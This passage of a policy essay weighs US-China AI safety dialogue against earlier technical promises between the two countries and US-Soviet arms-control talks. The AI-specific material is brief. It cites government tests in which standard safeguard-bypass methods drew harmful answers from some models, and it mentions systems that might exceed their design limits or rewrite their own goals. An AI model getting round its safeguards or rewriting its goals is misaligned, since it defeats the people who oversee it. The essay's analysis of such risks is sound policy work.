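That concession gives the leaders a role again, but supporters of expert exchange can reply that they need much less from a president than a negotiator does. Experts need permission to talk and a list of things they mustn't say, but no authority to concede anything. MacCarthy and Schonander would send senior officials with the specialists to provide that authorization. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes standing subgroups of technical officials and company representatives, modelled on the two militaries' maritime talks. Experts can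 also discuss a good deal of safety research without anyone's permission because it is already public. Chinese scientists' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI published in Jewish World Review.

Bessent came close to adopting this view in his November speech, but by early December there was no public sign that the two governments had compared their testing methods. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* called the status of the AI dialogue unclear.

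### When safety is expensive

Parallel action works only if each country finds the safety measure worthwhile regardless of what the other does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that thorough testing in one country prevents 3 units of harm at home and 3 in the other country, because cyberattacks and epidemics cross borders. If the testing costs 2 units, each country will do it whether or not the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

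If testing costs each country 4, neither will test alone, because it would spend 4 to avoid harm worth 3. Both would gain if both tested, because each would spend 4 and avoid harm worth 6. That would require an agreement, and each country would then be tempted to stop testing and rely on the other's tests, so the commitment problem returns in the cases where the two countries most need each other's help.

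Exchanging methods can still change which precautions a government finds worth taking on its own. If American experts show the Chinese a cheaper test, one that costs 2.5, China has reason to run it for its own sake. Better information about a danger may also convince a government that the harm at home is worse than it thought. This seems to me the best argument for the approach, because it explains how talk could change behaviour without anyone making a promise.

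Open-weight models are a harder case. An American rule against helping terrorists doesn't protect Americans from a terrorist who downloads a Chinese model. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and wants common guidelines because of it. Knight and Singer cite US government tests in which standard methods of getting around safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss how to make open models safer but wouldn't press China to restrict them, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. They are probably right about Beijing's reaction, but their dialogue would leave the decision to publish dangerous weights entirely to China.

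Slowing AI development requires an even greater sacrifice, and better tests will not make it a small one. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in late 2026 that their companies had slowed some internal development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the two governments to discuss a slower pace together, which goes well beyond comparing methods. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough if the technology becomes more dangerous, and would welcome binding agreements as a bonus.

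At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, senior Chinese experts rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount," but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. China could adopt such a rule regardless of what the United States was doing, though its testers would first need a reliable way to recognise these systems.

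## How earlier technical promises between US and Chinese leaders held up

Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced the cybersecurity deal that Stokes and Remler count against Beijing at a White House press conference on September 25, 2015. At the same press conference, Xi made a remark about disputed islands that American officials still hold against him. The two countries' presidents also made promises that decade about fentanyl, coolant gases and carbon emissions. All five promises, counting Xi's remark, had some technical content, and enough has changed since then to test them.

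### Hacking for trade secrets, 2015

American officials had complained for years that Chinese state hackers were stealing from American companies. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, explains that Washington accepted hacking for national security but not to help companies compete. No Chinese leader had recognised that distinction before.

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) records a promise by each government not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, if the intent was to give companies a competitive advantage. Most of that wording was specific enough for an expert to apply. But whether a government had broken the promise depended on what it knew and why it wanted the material, and neither president defined the line between national security and commercial purposes.

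The two governments then set up a ministerial dialogue, a hotline and a group of senior experts on norms for cyberspace. At the first ministerial meeting, they agreed on guidelines for what a request for help with an investigation should contain and how quickly the other side should answer, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). A year later, the hotline was open and the two sides were keeping a status report on shared cases, according to the department's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). Nearly all of this work concerned joint policing of criminals. Neither summary describes a way to check whether either government was stealing trade secrets itself.

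Private security companies did much of the public checking. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American firm that investigates network break-ins, covers 72 groups the firm suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counts 262 successful intrusions into organisations' networks, 182 of them in the United States. Monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

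The decline in Chinese intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi and Obama made their promise, so the promise cannot explain all of it. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking companies. Xi was also centralising the military's cyber units and punishing people who used state resources for their own ends. By August 2015 newspapers were reporting that Washington was preparing sanctions. Intrusions dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye's analysts thought Beijing might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity. FireEye concluded that the agreement was one point in a change that had been going on for years.

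The counts also cover only the break-ins that one company could see, and a switch to quieter methods would lower them even if the number of break-ins stayed the same. At least 13 groups kept breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise. One of them collected data on navigational software at an American technology company. Such software could be used by an airline or in a missile, and FireEye admitted that it is hard to classify such a theft without knowing who ends up using the data.

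Opinion of China's compliance stayed fairly favourable for almost three years. In June 2016 an American official said the government wasn't yet ready to say China was fully complying, according to NDTV. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found little evidence of blatant violations, but suggested that the word "knowingly" in the deal had encouraged Beijing to use hackers it could disown. In July 2018 James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies still thought the deal was largely working, but feared the trade war would destroy it, Mitchell reported in *CSIS' Lewis* (2018).

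Five months later the Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. They had allegedly broken into companies that store and process other firms' data, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the activity "violates the commitment that China made" (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). In July 2021 the department announced charges against four more people, three of them alleged state security officers (*Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*). China denies hacking companies, and no court has tried either case.

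Burke offers several explanations for the deal's decline. Beijing may never have meant to keep the promise for long, or Xi may have seen it as a personal pledge to Obama that lapsed when Trump took office. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the October 2017 statement by Trump's officials and their Chinese counterparts that they would keep implementing the 2015 understanding. The undefined boundary between commercial and national security spying better explains at least some of the decline. Chinese officials could treat technology with military uses as a matter of national security, and Trump's administration made that easier by describing economic security as national security. The Cipher Brief adds that China had never admitted to commercial spying, so it gave up little by making the promise.

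The 2015 promise didn't protect government agencies, and that limit still matters in newer accusations. In August 2026 the Justice Department said that a company in Nanjing had run hacking platforms for Chinese intelligence and the military, according to The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. Most of the organisations it named were government agencies. The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026) reported that the department edited its statement two days later to say that the high-profile organisations were targets, which doesn't mean the hackers got into all of them. The department had to correct its account of who had been hacked, and proving that a foreign government "knowingly" supported a contractor's theft would be even harder.

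### The Spratly Islands, 2015

China had been building artificial islands on reefs in the Spratlys, a group in the South China Sea that several countries claim. In the Obama administration's transcript, *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi says that this construction did not "target or impact any country" and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization". He was speaking through an interpreter and describing an intention. The White House fact sheet on the visit covers subjects as minor as tourism and ivory but does not mention the islands. The two governments did not set up a group to work out what Xi's words meant.

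China's foreign ministry soon gave the pledge its own meaning. In October 2015 its spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that American patrols and exercises were militarising the sea, and that China therefore had to put some military facilities on the reefs (The Diplomat, *China Won't 'Militarize' the South China Sea*, 2015). The ministry also described these facilities as limited and for "defense purposes only". The Diplomat (2016) took this to mean that China's definition of militarisation had never included defensive weapons. An earlier article in The Diplomat (2016) interpreted the pledge even more narrowly, as a promise that China wouldn't be the first to organise its forces there for a military confrontation.

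Anyone with satellite pictures could follow the construction that came next. In June and July 2016, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project at a Washington think tank, noticed hexagonal structures going up on the three largest bases. By December, its analysts had identified large anti-aircraft guns, and probably weapons for shooting down incoming missiles, at every Chinese outpost in the Spratlys. China's foreign ministry replied that defensive equipment on its own territory had "nothing to do with militarization", according to Beijing Review's *Deployment of Defensive Facilities on South China Sea Islands Legitimate*.

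In spring 2018 American intelligence sources said China had deployed anti-ship cruise missiles and surface-to-air missiles on the three big bases. AMTI had seen the missile shelters appear a year earlier, but couldn't tell from above whether the missiles were still inside after the exercises ended. In 2020 the State Department accused Xi of breaking his promise (The Washington Times, 2020). Two years later the American commander in the region said China had fully militarised at least three of the islands, with fighter jets as well as missiles (Radio Free Asia, *US says 3 China bases in South China Sea now fully militarized*, 2022). In December 2025 AMTI described new sites that probably house jamming equipment, and nine fortified positions on Mischief Reef that could hold artillery or rockets.

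China militarized the Spratly Islands, in the ordinary sense of the word, after Xi had said it didn't intend to. An anti-ship missile that can hit a vessel nearly 300 nautical miles away does more than defend a runway. But Beijing has never had to concede the point, because the two governments hadn't agreed on which weapons would count as militarization, and better images of the islands could not have settled that disagreement.

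### Fentanyl, 2018

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a few milligrams can kill. In the 2010s, sellers in China mailed it directly to American buyers. When the Chinese government banned one version, chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell a new drug that was still legal.

Trump and Xi discussed fentanyl over dinner in Buenos Aires on December 1, 2018. The White House announced that Xi had agreed to make fentanyl a controlled substance. Taken literally, that promised nothing new, since China already controlled fentanyl and more than twenty related drugs. The useful promise was in the Chinese statement, which said that China would control fentanyl-type substances as a whole class, including versions nobody had made yet.

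To write a rule that covers a whole class of drugs, chemists have to describe what the drugs have in common. The Chinese rule, which took effect on May 1, 2019, covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of four listed kinds of change to the molecule. The drafters could draw on a similar class rule that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had adopted in February 2018, and drug officials from the two countries had worked together for years.

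Outsiders could read the rule on the day China published it, and American customs officers could check whether parcels kept arriving. American officials later reported that direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China had fallen almost to nothing. China kept the rule even though Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods nine days after it took effect and accused Xi in August 2019 of failing to stop the fentanyl trade. That November, a court in Hebei province convicted nine people in a smuggling case that had begun with an American tip.

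US deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, still rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 71,000 in 2021, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Chinese suppliers had begun selling precursors, the chemicals from which fentanyl is made, to Mexican gangs that produced the drug themselves. Xi hadn't promised to control every precursor, so China could keep its word even as deaths rose.

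Precursors are harder for China to control, because many have legitimate uses and drug makers can easily substitute new ones. Beijing has also treated cooperation on them as something to trade. It suspended joint work on drugs in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed it after the Woodside summit. It controlled three more precursors in September 2024 and, after the Busan summit, began requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to North America. The 2019 class rule stayed in force throughout, including while cooperation was suspended.

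### Coolant gases, 2013

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used in many refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers adopted them because they don't damage the ozone layer, but many HFCs warm the planet more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

In June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Obama and Xi agreed to work with other countries to "phase down" HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The commitment had no date, quantity or baseline, but it mattered because China had until then resisted using the treaty for HFCs. Three months later, at the G20 summit in St Petersburg, the two presidents backed a formal negotiating group to deal with costs, technology, safety and a possible amendment to the treaty.

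The negotiators needed three more years. In October 2016, in the Rwandan capital, countries adopted the Kigali Amendment, which turned the presidents' verb into this schedule:

| Step | United States and most developed countries | China and most developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Years that set the HFC baseline | 2011 to 2013 | 2020 to 2022 |
| First duty | 10 percent cut by 2019 | Freeze in 2024 |
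| Second | 40 percent cut by 2024 | 10 percent cut by 2029 |
| Third | 70 percent cut by 2029 | 30 percent cut by 2035 |
| Fourth | 80 percent cut by 2034 | 50 percent cut by 2040 |
| Last | 85 percent cut by 2036 | 80 percent cut by 2045 |

Both baselines also include an allowance for an older family of coolants. The presidents could not have worked out numbers this detailed in a meeting. Much of the reason China accepted them is that its factories could keep expanding until 2022 without breaking any limit. A fund under the treaty also helps developing countries pay to convert their plants. In the United States, chemical companies that sold the replacement gases lobbied for the phase-down, and Congress wrote it into a law that Trump signed in December 2020. China joined the amendment in 2021 and the United States in 2022.

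Each government reports its production and use every year, and scientists can check the reports against measurements of the air. They had already done this with CFC-11, a gas that the Montreal Protocol bans. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that emissions were rising when they should have been falling. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China* (Rigby et al., 2019) used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

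The HFC promise has held so far, through three changes of party in the White House and a trade war. China has set production quotas since 2024, but its first obligation was only to stop production from growing. The deep cuts are due in the 2040s, when Xi and the others who negotiated the deal will probably no longer be in charge.

### Climate targets, 2014

In Beijing in November 2014, Obama and Xi announced their countries' climate targets together. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and planned to get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by that year. A joint working group on climate had been meeting since 2013. Both countries carried the targets into the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own goal and reports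 its progress.

At the 2015 press conference, Obama pointed to two US measures for carrying out these promises, the Clean Power Plan, which he had just issued to reduce emissions from power stations, and a $3 billion pledge to a UN fund for poorer countries. He also welcomed China's plan for a national market in emission permits.

The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan five months later, and it never took effect. Obama had paid $1 billion of the $3 billion when he left office, and Trump stopped the payments. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and it left in November 2020. It rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026.

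The 2014 promise was about emissions and came before the Paris Agreement existed, so leaving the agreement didn't in itself break it. But the United States missed its emissions target by a wide margin. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that US emissions in 2025 were about 18 percent below the 2005 level.

China's record is better, though uneven. Its emissions permit market opened in 2021, four years late, at first covered only power companies, and set no fixed ceiling on their total emissions. But by 2024 the country was getting nearly 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources, six years ahead of its target. Analysts found that its carbon dioxide emissions were flat or slightly falling from early 2024 through 2025, so they may have peaked. Critics in 2014 had called the Chinese target too easy, and Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, complained that it required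 China to do nothing for 16 years. He was too harsh, but China had its own reasons to meet the target, and they remained after Washington pulled out. These included polluted air in its cities, dependence on imported oil, and a growing industry in solar panels and electric cars.

### What the kept promises had in common

The table scores the cases on four features. Several of the entries are open to dispute.

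| Promise | Precise wording | Working group | Outside means of checking | Fit with own interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 2015 | Partly | Yes | Partly; break-ins are visible, motives are not | Partly, under threat of sanctions | Fewer intrusions at first; US charges of violation from 2018 |
| Spratlys, 2015 | No | No | Yes | No | Broken, except on China's definition |
| Fentanyl, 2018 | Yes, in the Chinese version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept, but the trade moved to precursors |
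| HFCs, 2013 | Only from 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept so far |
| Climate, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | China yes; the United States depended on who was president | China largely on course; the United States missed |

Whether a promise fit the government's own interest is the only feature that matches the results for all five promises. The American climate target was the most exact of the five when the presidents made it, and it had a working group and good data to check it against, but the United States still missed it. China armed the Spratly bases even though they were visible from space. A mix of Xi's own reforms and American threats best explains the early decline in hacking, and neither depended on the wording of the promise.

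Expert follow-up and monitoring still mattered. Without experts there would be no Kigali schedule and no definition of a fentanyl-type drug, and a government can't keep a promise to phase something down until someone decides how much and by when. The Spratly remark was the only promise of the five with no expert follow-up, and the two sides never agreed on what its central word meant. Monitoring helped where a rule already defined the offence, as with CFC-11.

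A government's interests can also change, and the other side can sometimes change them. Washington did this by threatening sanctions in 2015, and a fund did it for China's coolant factories. But a promise secured this way may last only as long as the threat or the funding. Two of the more durable promises had become domestic rules that someone at home would defend, or at least that nobody powerful wanted gone. The American president who twice left the Paris Agreement also signed the HFC law, which American manufacturers wanted. Leaders had given much the same kind of promise in both cases, so domestic support probably made the difference.

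Beijing broke or stretched two promises. Washington failed to keep one, which gives Chinese officials a very strong reason to doubt American commitments. This record doesn't fit the sceptics' picture of an unreliable China and an exasperated United States. It also weakens the leaders-first view, although at Sunnylands the presidents unblocked a subject on which their negotiators had been stuck.

The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is the AI agreement that most resembles the Spratly remark. An official described it orally, its main term has no agreed meaning, and neither government has appointed anyone to define it. It is also much harder for outsiders to verify than an island base.

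Five cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. If each of the four features had been present or absent at random in each case, with no effect on the result, there would still be about a one in eight chance that at least one feature matched the results in all five. The real cases are weaker evidence than that because they aren't independent. Four involve the same two presidents, and two come from a single press conference. They are also famous cases, chosen by people who already knew how they had ended, and any such list would miss dull promises that officials quietly kept.

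A separate problem with the interest column is that it is easy to decide after the fact that a government kept a promise because it wanted to. In 2013 an analyst could have argued that China, with its huge coolant industry, had good reason to resist a phase-down, and Chinese negotiators had argued that for several years. In a fair test, experts would write down each government's interests before anyone knew the outcome, but nobody did so for these five promises.

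## How American and Soviet leaders divided the work with their experts

The record of the five US-China promises shows how each turned out, but little about who worked out what. The American files on arms talks with the Soviet Union are much more open. They show presidents, envoys and scientists over three decades, sometimes working together and sometimes keeping information from each other.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

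In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests, which pressured the United States to do the same. Before deciding, Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Nikita Khrushchev to have scientists study whether anyone could detect violations of a test ban, according to the National Security Archive.

Khrushchev at first objected that a test ban was a political question, not a scientific one. Eisenhower replied that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant that the scientists would find out whether one was possible. So the two delegations arrived in Geneva on July 1 with different mandates. The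 United States sent physicists and seismologists, with three fairly junior diplomats to observe, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

Underground tests were the hard part. A deeply buried explosion gives itself away only by seismic waves, and so does an earthquake. The scientists relied on the first movement of the ground to tell them apart. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every station should record an upward jolt first. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should record a downward one. The experts wanted at least five clear recordings of each event. To estimate how often they would get them, they had data from a single contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

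Every extra monitoring post would also put more foreigners on Soviet soil. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of explosions of one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested raising the threshold to five kilotons, and both sides accepted 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the CIA scientist Herbert Scoville put the Soviet share at 15 to 20 posts, each with 30 or more staff. Between 20 and 100 events a year would still look suspicious enough to need a visit. Scoville thought the Soviets had made large political concessions on the posts, on sampling flights with foreign observers aboard, and on the principle of inspection, and he believed they had no plan to cheat.

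The experts left open who could order an inspection. The West wanted any unexplained event to trigger one, and the Soviets wanted a veto.

The United States then set off more underground explosions in October 1958, and two produced useful seismic records. The signals were only about 60 percent as strong as Rainier had led scientists to expect, and the first jolt was harder to make out. At the end of December, senior American officials considered a finding that the experts' conclusions about five kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20 KT", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion.

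Soviet negotiators refused to consider the new data, saying the Americans had used different instruments from those the experts had specified. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that exploding a bomb in a big enough cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* describes the improvements the panel suggested to the network, including automatic stations 170 kilometres apart. But when Soviet, British and American scientists met again in late 1959, each country's group reached separate conclusions.

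By early 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the remaining dispute over a test ban was how many inspections to allow. John F. Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. That summer they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

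The American scientists had been much too pessimistic. Romney's estimate included 100 to 500 confusing earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China, and by the early 1970s the true figure had turned out to be roughly zero. Part of the error lay in the formula that linked an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, to its seismic magnitude, m:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

On this formula, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above that magnitude, and the Soviets accepted the threshold, though with a moratorium on smaller tests. Richards and Zavales give the formulas that seismologists later worked out for each country's main test site:

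Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

By these estimates, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to 10 to 11 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Semipalatinsk, because the rock there transmits more of the explosion's energy. The same magnitude limit would therefore have been about four times stricter for the Soviets, which the negotiators did not know.

The scientists were only partly to blame for this. They had very little data, and their superiors had not decided how much undetected cheating to accept under a treaty, so every new estimate reopened the question. The American panel's recommendations raised annual spending on seismology from about $0.7 million to many times that. By the late 1960s, seismologists could provide the monitoring Washington had wanted in 1963.

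### Kissinger's private channel, 1971 to 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation. By late 1970 they were stuck. Moscow wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, while Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles too. In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, began to explore a compromise with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control* notes that Nixon and Kissinger didn't tell senior national security officials that the talks with Dobrynin existed.

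The secret caused trouble in May. On a boat trip, Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, talked to Smith for five hours about a deal much like the one Kissinger had offered Dobrynin. Smith took it for a new Soviet proposal. Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin in alarm, because Washington would now have to answer Semenov formally and he couldn't tell Smith why that was a problem. He predicted "total confusion", according to the transcript in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Dobrynin replied that the Soviet delegation didn't know about the private talks either.

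Smith finally heard about them over breakfast on May 19, the day before Nixon announced the result. He liked the outcome, but in his own account of that day, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he calls the drafting imprecise and disclaims responsibility for it. Kissinger told him that only secrecy could have produced the outcome. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the delegation, was less sure, and said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that the delegations could have reached a similar result if their governments had let them explore the same ideas. Nixon chose to give that authority to Kissinger rather than Smith.

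The channel did break the deadlock. The two governments agreed to concentrate on an ABM treaty and negotiate some limits on offensive weapons alongside it. But the May announcement left unclear whether those limits covered missiles on submarines. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze, 1987* (1987), Nitze, another member of the delegation, recalled that Dobrynin had asked about this and that Kissinger, after consulting Nixon, said it wasn't very important. The heads of the American armed forces considered the question very important. The Soviets at first argued that submarines fell outside the deal, and the Americans needed almost a year to get them back in.

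In April 1972, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered a ceiling of 950 missiles on about 62 submarines. The American ceiling became 710 missiles on 44. The governments still disagreed about how many Soviet submarines to count at the start. The starting count would determine how many old weapons Moscow had to scrap as it built new ones. On May 21, five days before the signing, Kissinger told Smith that the Soviet figure of 48 was unacceptable and that the real one was 41 to 43 (Kissinger, 1972, *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*).

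Kissinger was still arguing about the submarine missile figures in Moscow on May 25, now with Leonid Smirnov, who ran Soviet nuclear weapons production. They paused while Kissinger went to *Swan Lake* with Nixon, and resumed at 11:30 p.m. Kissinger insisted that his figures had always included two older classes of submarine. Dobrynin answered that this was true of one figure they had discussed but not of the other. No delegation had been present at their earlier talks to keep a common record. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records the whole exchange, including Kissinger's proposed compromise. The Soviet count would start from 740 missiles on nuclear-powered submarines and exclude about 70 on old diesel boats, but any modern missile put on a diesel boat would count towards the Soviet ceiling of 950. To reach that ceiling, the Soviets would have to retire 210 older launchers.

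Nitze thought Kissinger was "not quite adequately versed in all the details", whereas Smirnov knew them all. Nitze said the agreement differed in some respects from what Kissinger believed he had accepted, and that the United States had to give something up to correct it later. Nitze was furious about the terms at the time, so he is not a neutral witness, but the confusion over the older submarines supports his account.

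Nixon and Brezhnev dealt with one technical term themselves. They agreed that missile silos shouldn't become "significantly" bigger, and Brezhnev asked whether that meant 5 percent or 10. Nixon suggested 10 or 15 and proposed leaving the details to "professors", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit. The resulting understanding, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), limited increases in silo dimensions to "10-15 percent". But a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper holds 52 percent more. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, negotiators replaced the phrase with a 32 percent limit on the increase in volume.

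The two sides never agreed on what made a missile "heavy". A National Security Council paper from that May shows that the Americans wanted the line at 70 cubic metres, just above the Soviet SS-11 and far below the 220 cubic metres of the SS-9. When the Soviets refused, the American delegation announced its own definition, which counted a missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile. The Soviets soon began deploying the SS-19, which was much larger than the SS-11 it replaced. American critics called this a violation, but the Soviets had never accepted the definition.

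The ABM treaty, signed on the same day, was tighter. The delegations had spent more than two years on it, down to the power and antenna area of radars, and it lasted three decades. Nitze also wanted a precise definition of testing a component "in an ABM mode", but the Soviets wouldn't agree to the American one, which left a gap in the treaty.

### One night in Reykjavik, 1986

The question of what the ABM treaty allowed came back in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against missiles, including some in space. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to stop it. When the two leaders met in Reykjavik on October 11, 1986, they left the numbers for offensive weapons to a working group. Nitze, by then an adviser to Reagan, led the American side, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, led the Soviet side.

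The group began at eight in the evening and worked until after six the next morning. Both sides wanted to halve their long-range nuclear forces, but the Soviets proposed to halve each category separately, which would have preserved their lead in land-based missiles. The Americans wanted both countries to end up with equal ceilings. The group broke off at about two in the morning. Nitze went to wake the secretary of state, George Shultz, and Akhromeyev came back an hour later ready to accept equal ceilings.

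The group settled on limits of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads for each side. It also agreed to count a bomber armed with bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead. Such a bomber might carry a dozen weapons or more, but it is slow and has to get past air defences, so it is a poor choice for a surprise attack. Both limits and the bomber rule went into the START treaty of 1991.

Reagan and Gorbachev spent the last hours of the summit on missile defence. Gorbachev wanted both countries to confine research and testing on space-based defences to laboratories for ten years. Reagan wanted to allow any testing he thought the ABM treaty permitted. Neither had defined "laboratory" precisely enough to settle, for instance, whether scientists could test a sensor in orbit. They failed to agree, and the summit ended without a deal, even on the weapons that Nitze and Akhromeyev had negotiated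 over.

Experts could have listed which experiments belonged in a laboratory, and in 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed limits on particular devices in space, but the Reagan administration didn't want to negotiate about them. Gorbachev hoped to use the word "laboratory" to restrict SDI, and Reagan rejected it for that reason, so a better definition would probably have made the disagreement clearer without ending it. Nitze knew he had little room to negotiate. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of a book about him, his suggestion of giving up some aspects of SDI had already made the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, suspicious of him. The Soviets dropped their demand for a deal on SDI in 1989, and START followed.

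### Measuring each other's explosions, 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate hadn't approved it, and many officials in Washington believed that the Soviets were breaking it. Some of the suspicion came from the difference in rock that had gone unnoticed in 1960. By later formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.1. The Nevada formula would give a yield of more than 450 kilotons for the same magnitude. American analysts knew that they had to correct for the difference, but argued for years about how much.

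Washington wanted to measure Soviet tests with CORRTEX. In this method, engineers place an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens reveals the yield. The Soviets preferred to record the tremors from many miles away (Los Angeles Times, 1987). In September 1987 the two foreign ministers agreed in principle to a joint experiment, but not on the method. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva to help resolve this, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. In December negotiators agreed that the experiment could use either method, on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons (Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*). At that month's summit in Washington, the two leaders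 committed to designing and conducting the experiment.

The Soviets attended a nuclear test in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the Americans attended one at Semipalatinsk on September 14. To prepare, the governments exchanged rock samples and the yields of past tests. An American quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* said the United States had never seen Soviet yields or geological data before. That information was by itself relevant to a dispute that readings from distant seismometers had not settled.

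In June 1990, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols that gave each country the right to measure the other's larger tests on site. Washington had long demanded this for any test above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the treaty's ratification that December to the experiment's success. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) add in *The Politics of Verification* that the renegotiation changed attitudes about whether the Soviets had been complying. But Gorbachev's openness to inspection made this possible, and earlier Soviet leaders would probably have refused the visit.

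### What each level contributed

Experts chose what to count and how to measure it. No leader would have come up with the bomber rule or known where to put the cable. Leaders decided which programmes to give up and how much risk of cheating to accept. The experts of 1958 couldn't make those decisions for them, however good their data became.

Most of the trouble came from questions that were both technical and political. The terms "significantly" and "laboratory" seemed minor, but the definition of the first affected how powerful a missile each country could build, and the definition of the second affected the future of SDI. If someone had identified these terms before the summits, the experts could have told each leader what he would give up under each possible definition. Nixon and Brezhnev might still have chosen 15 percent, but they would have known what the percentage measured.

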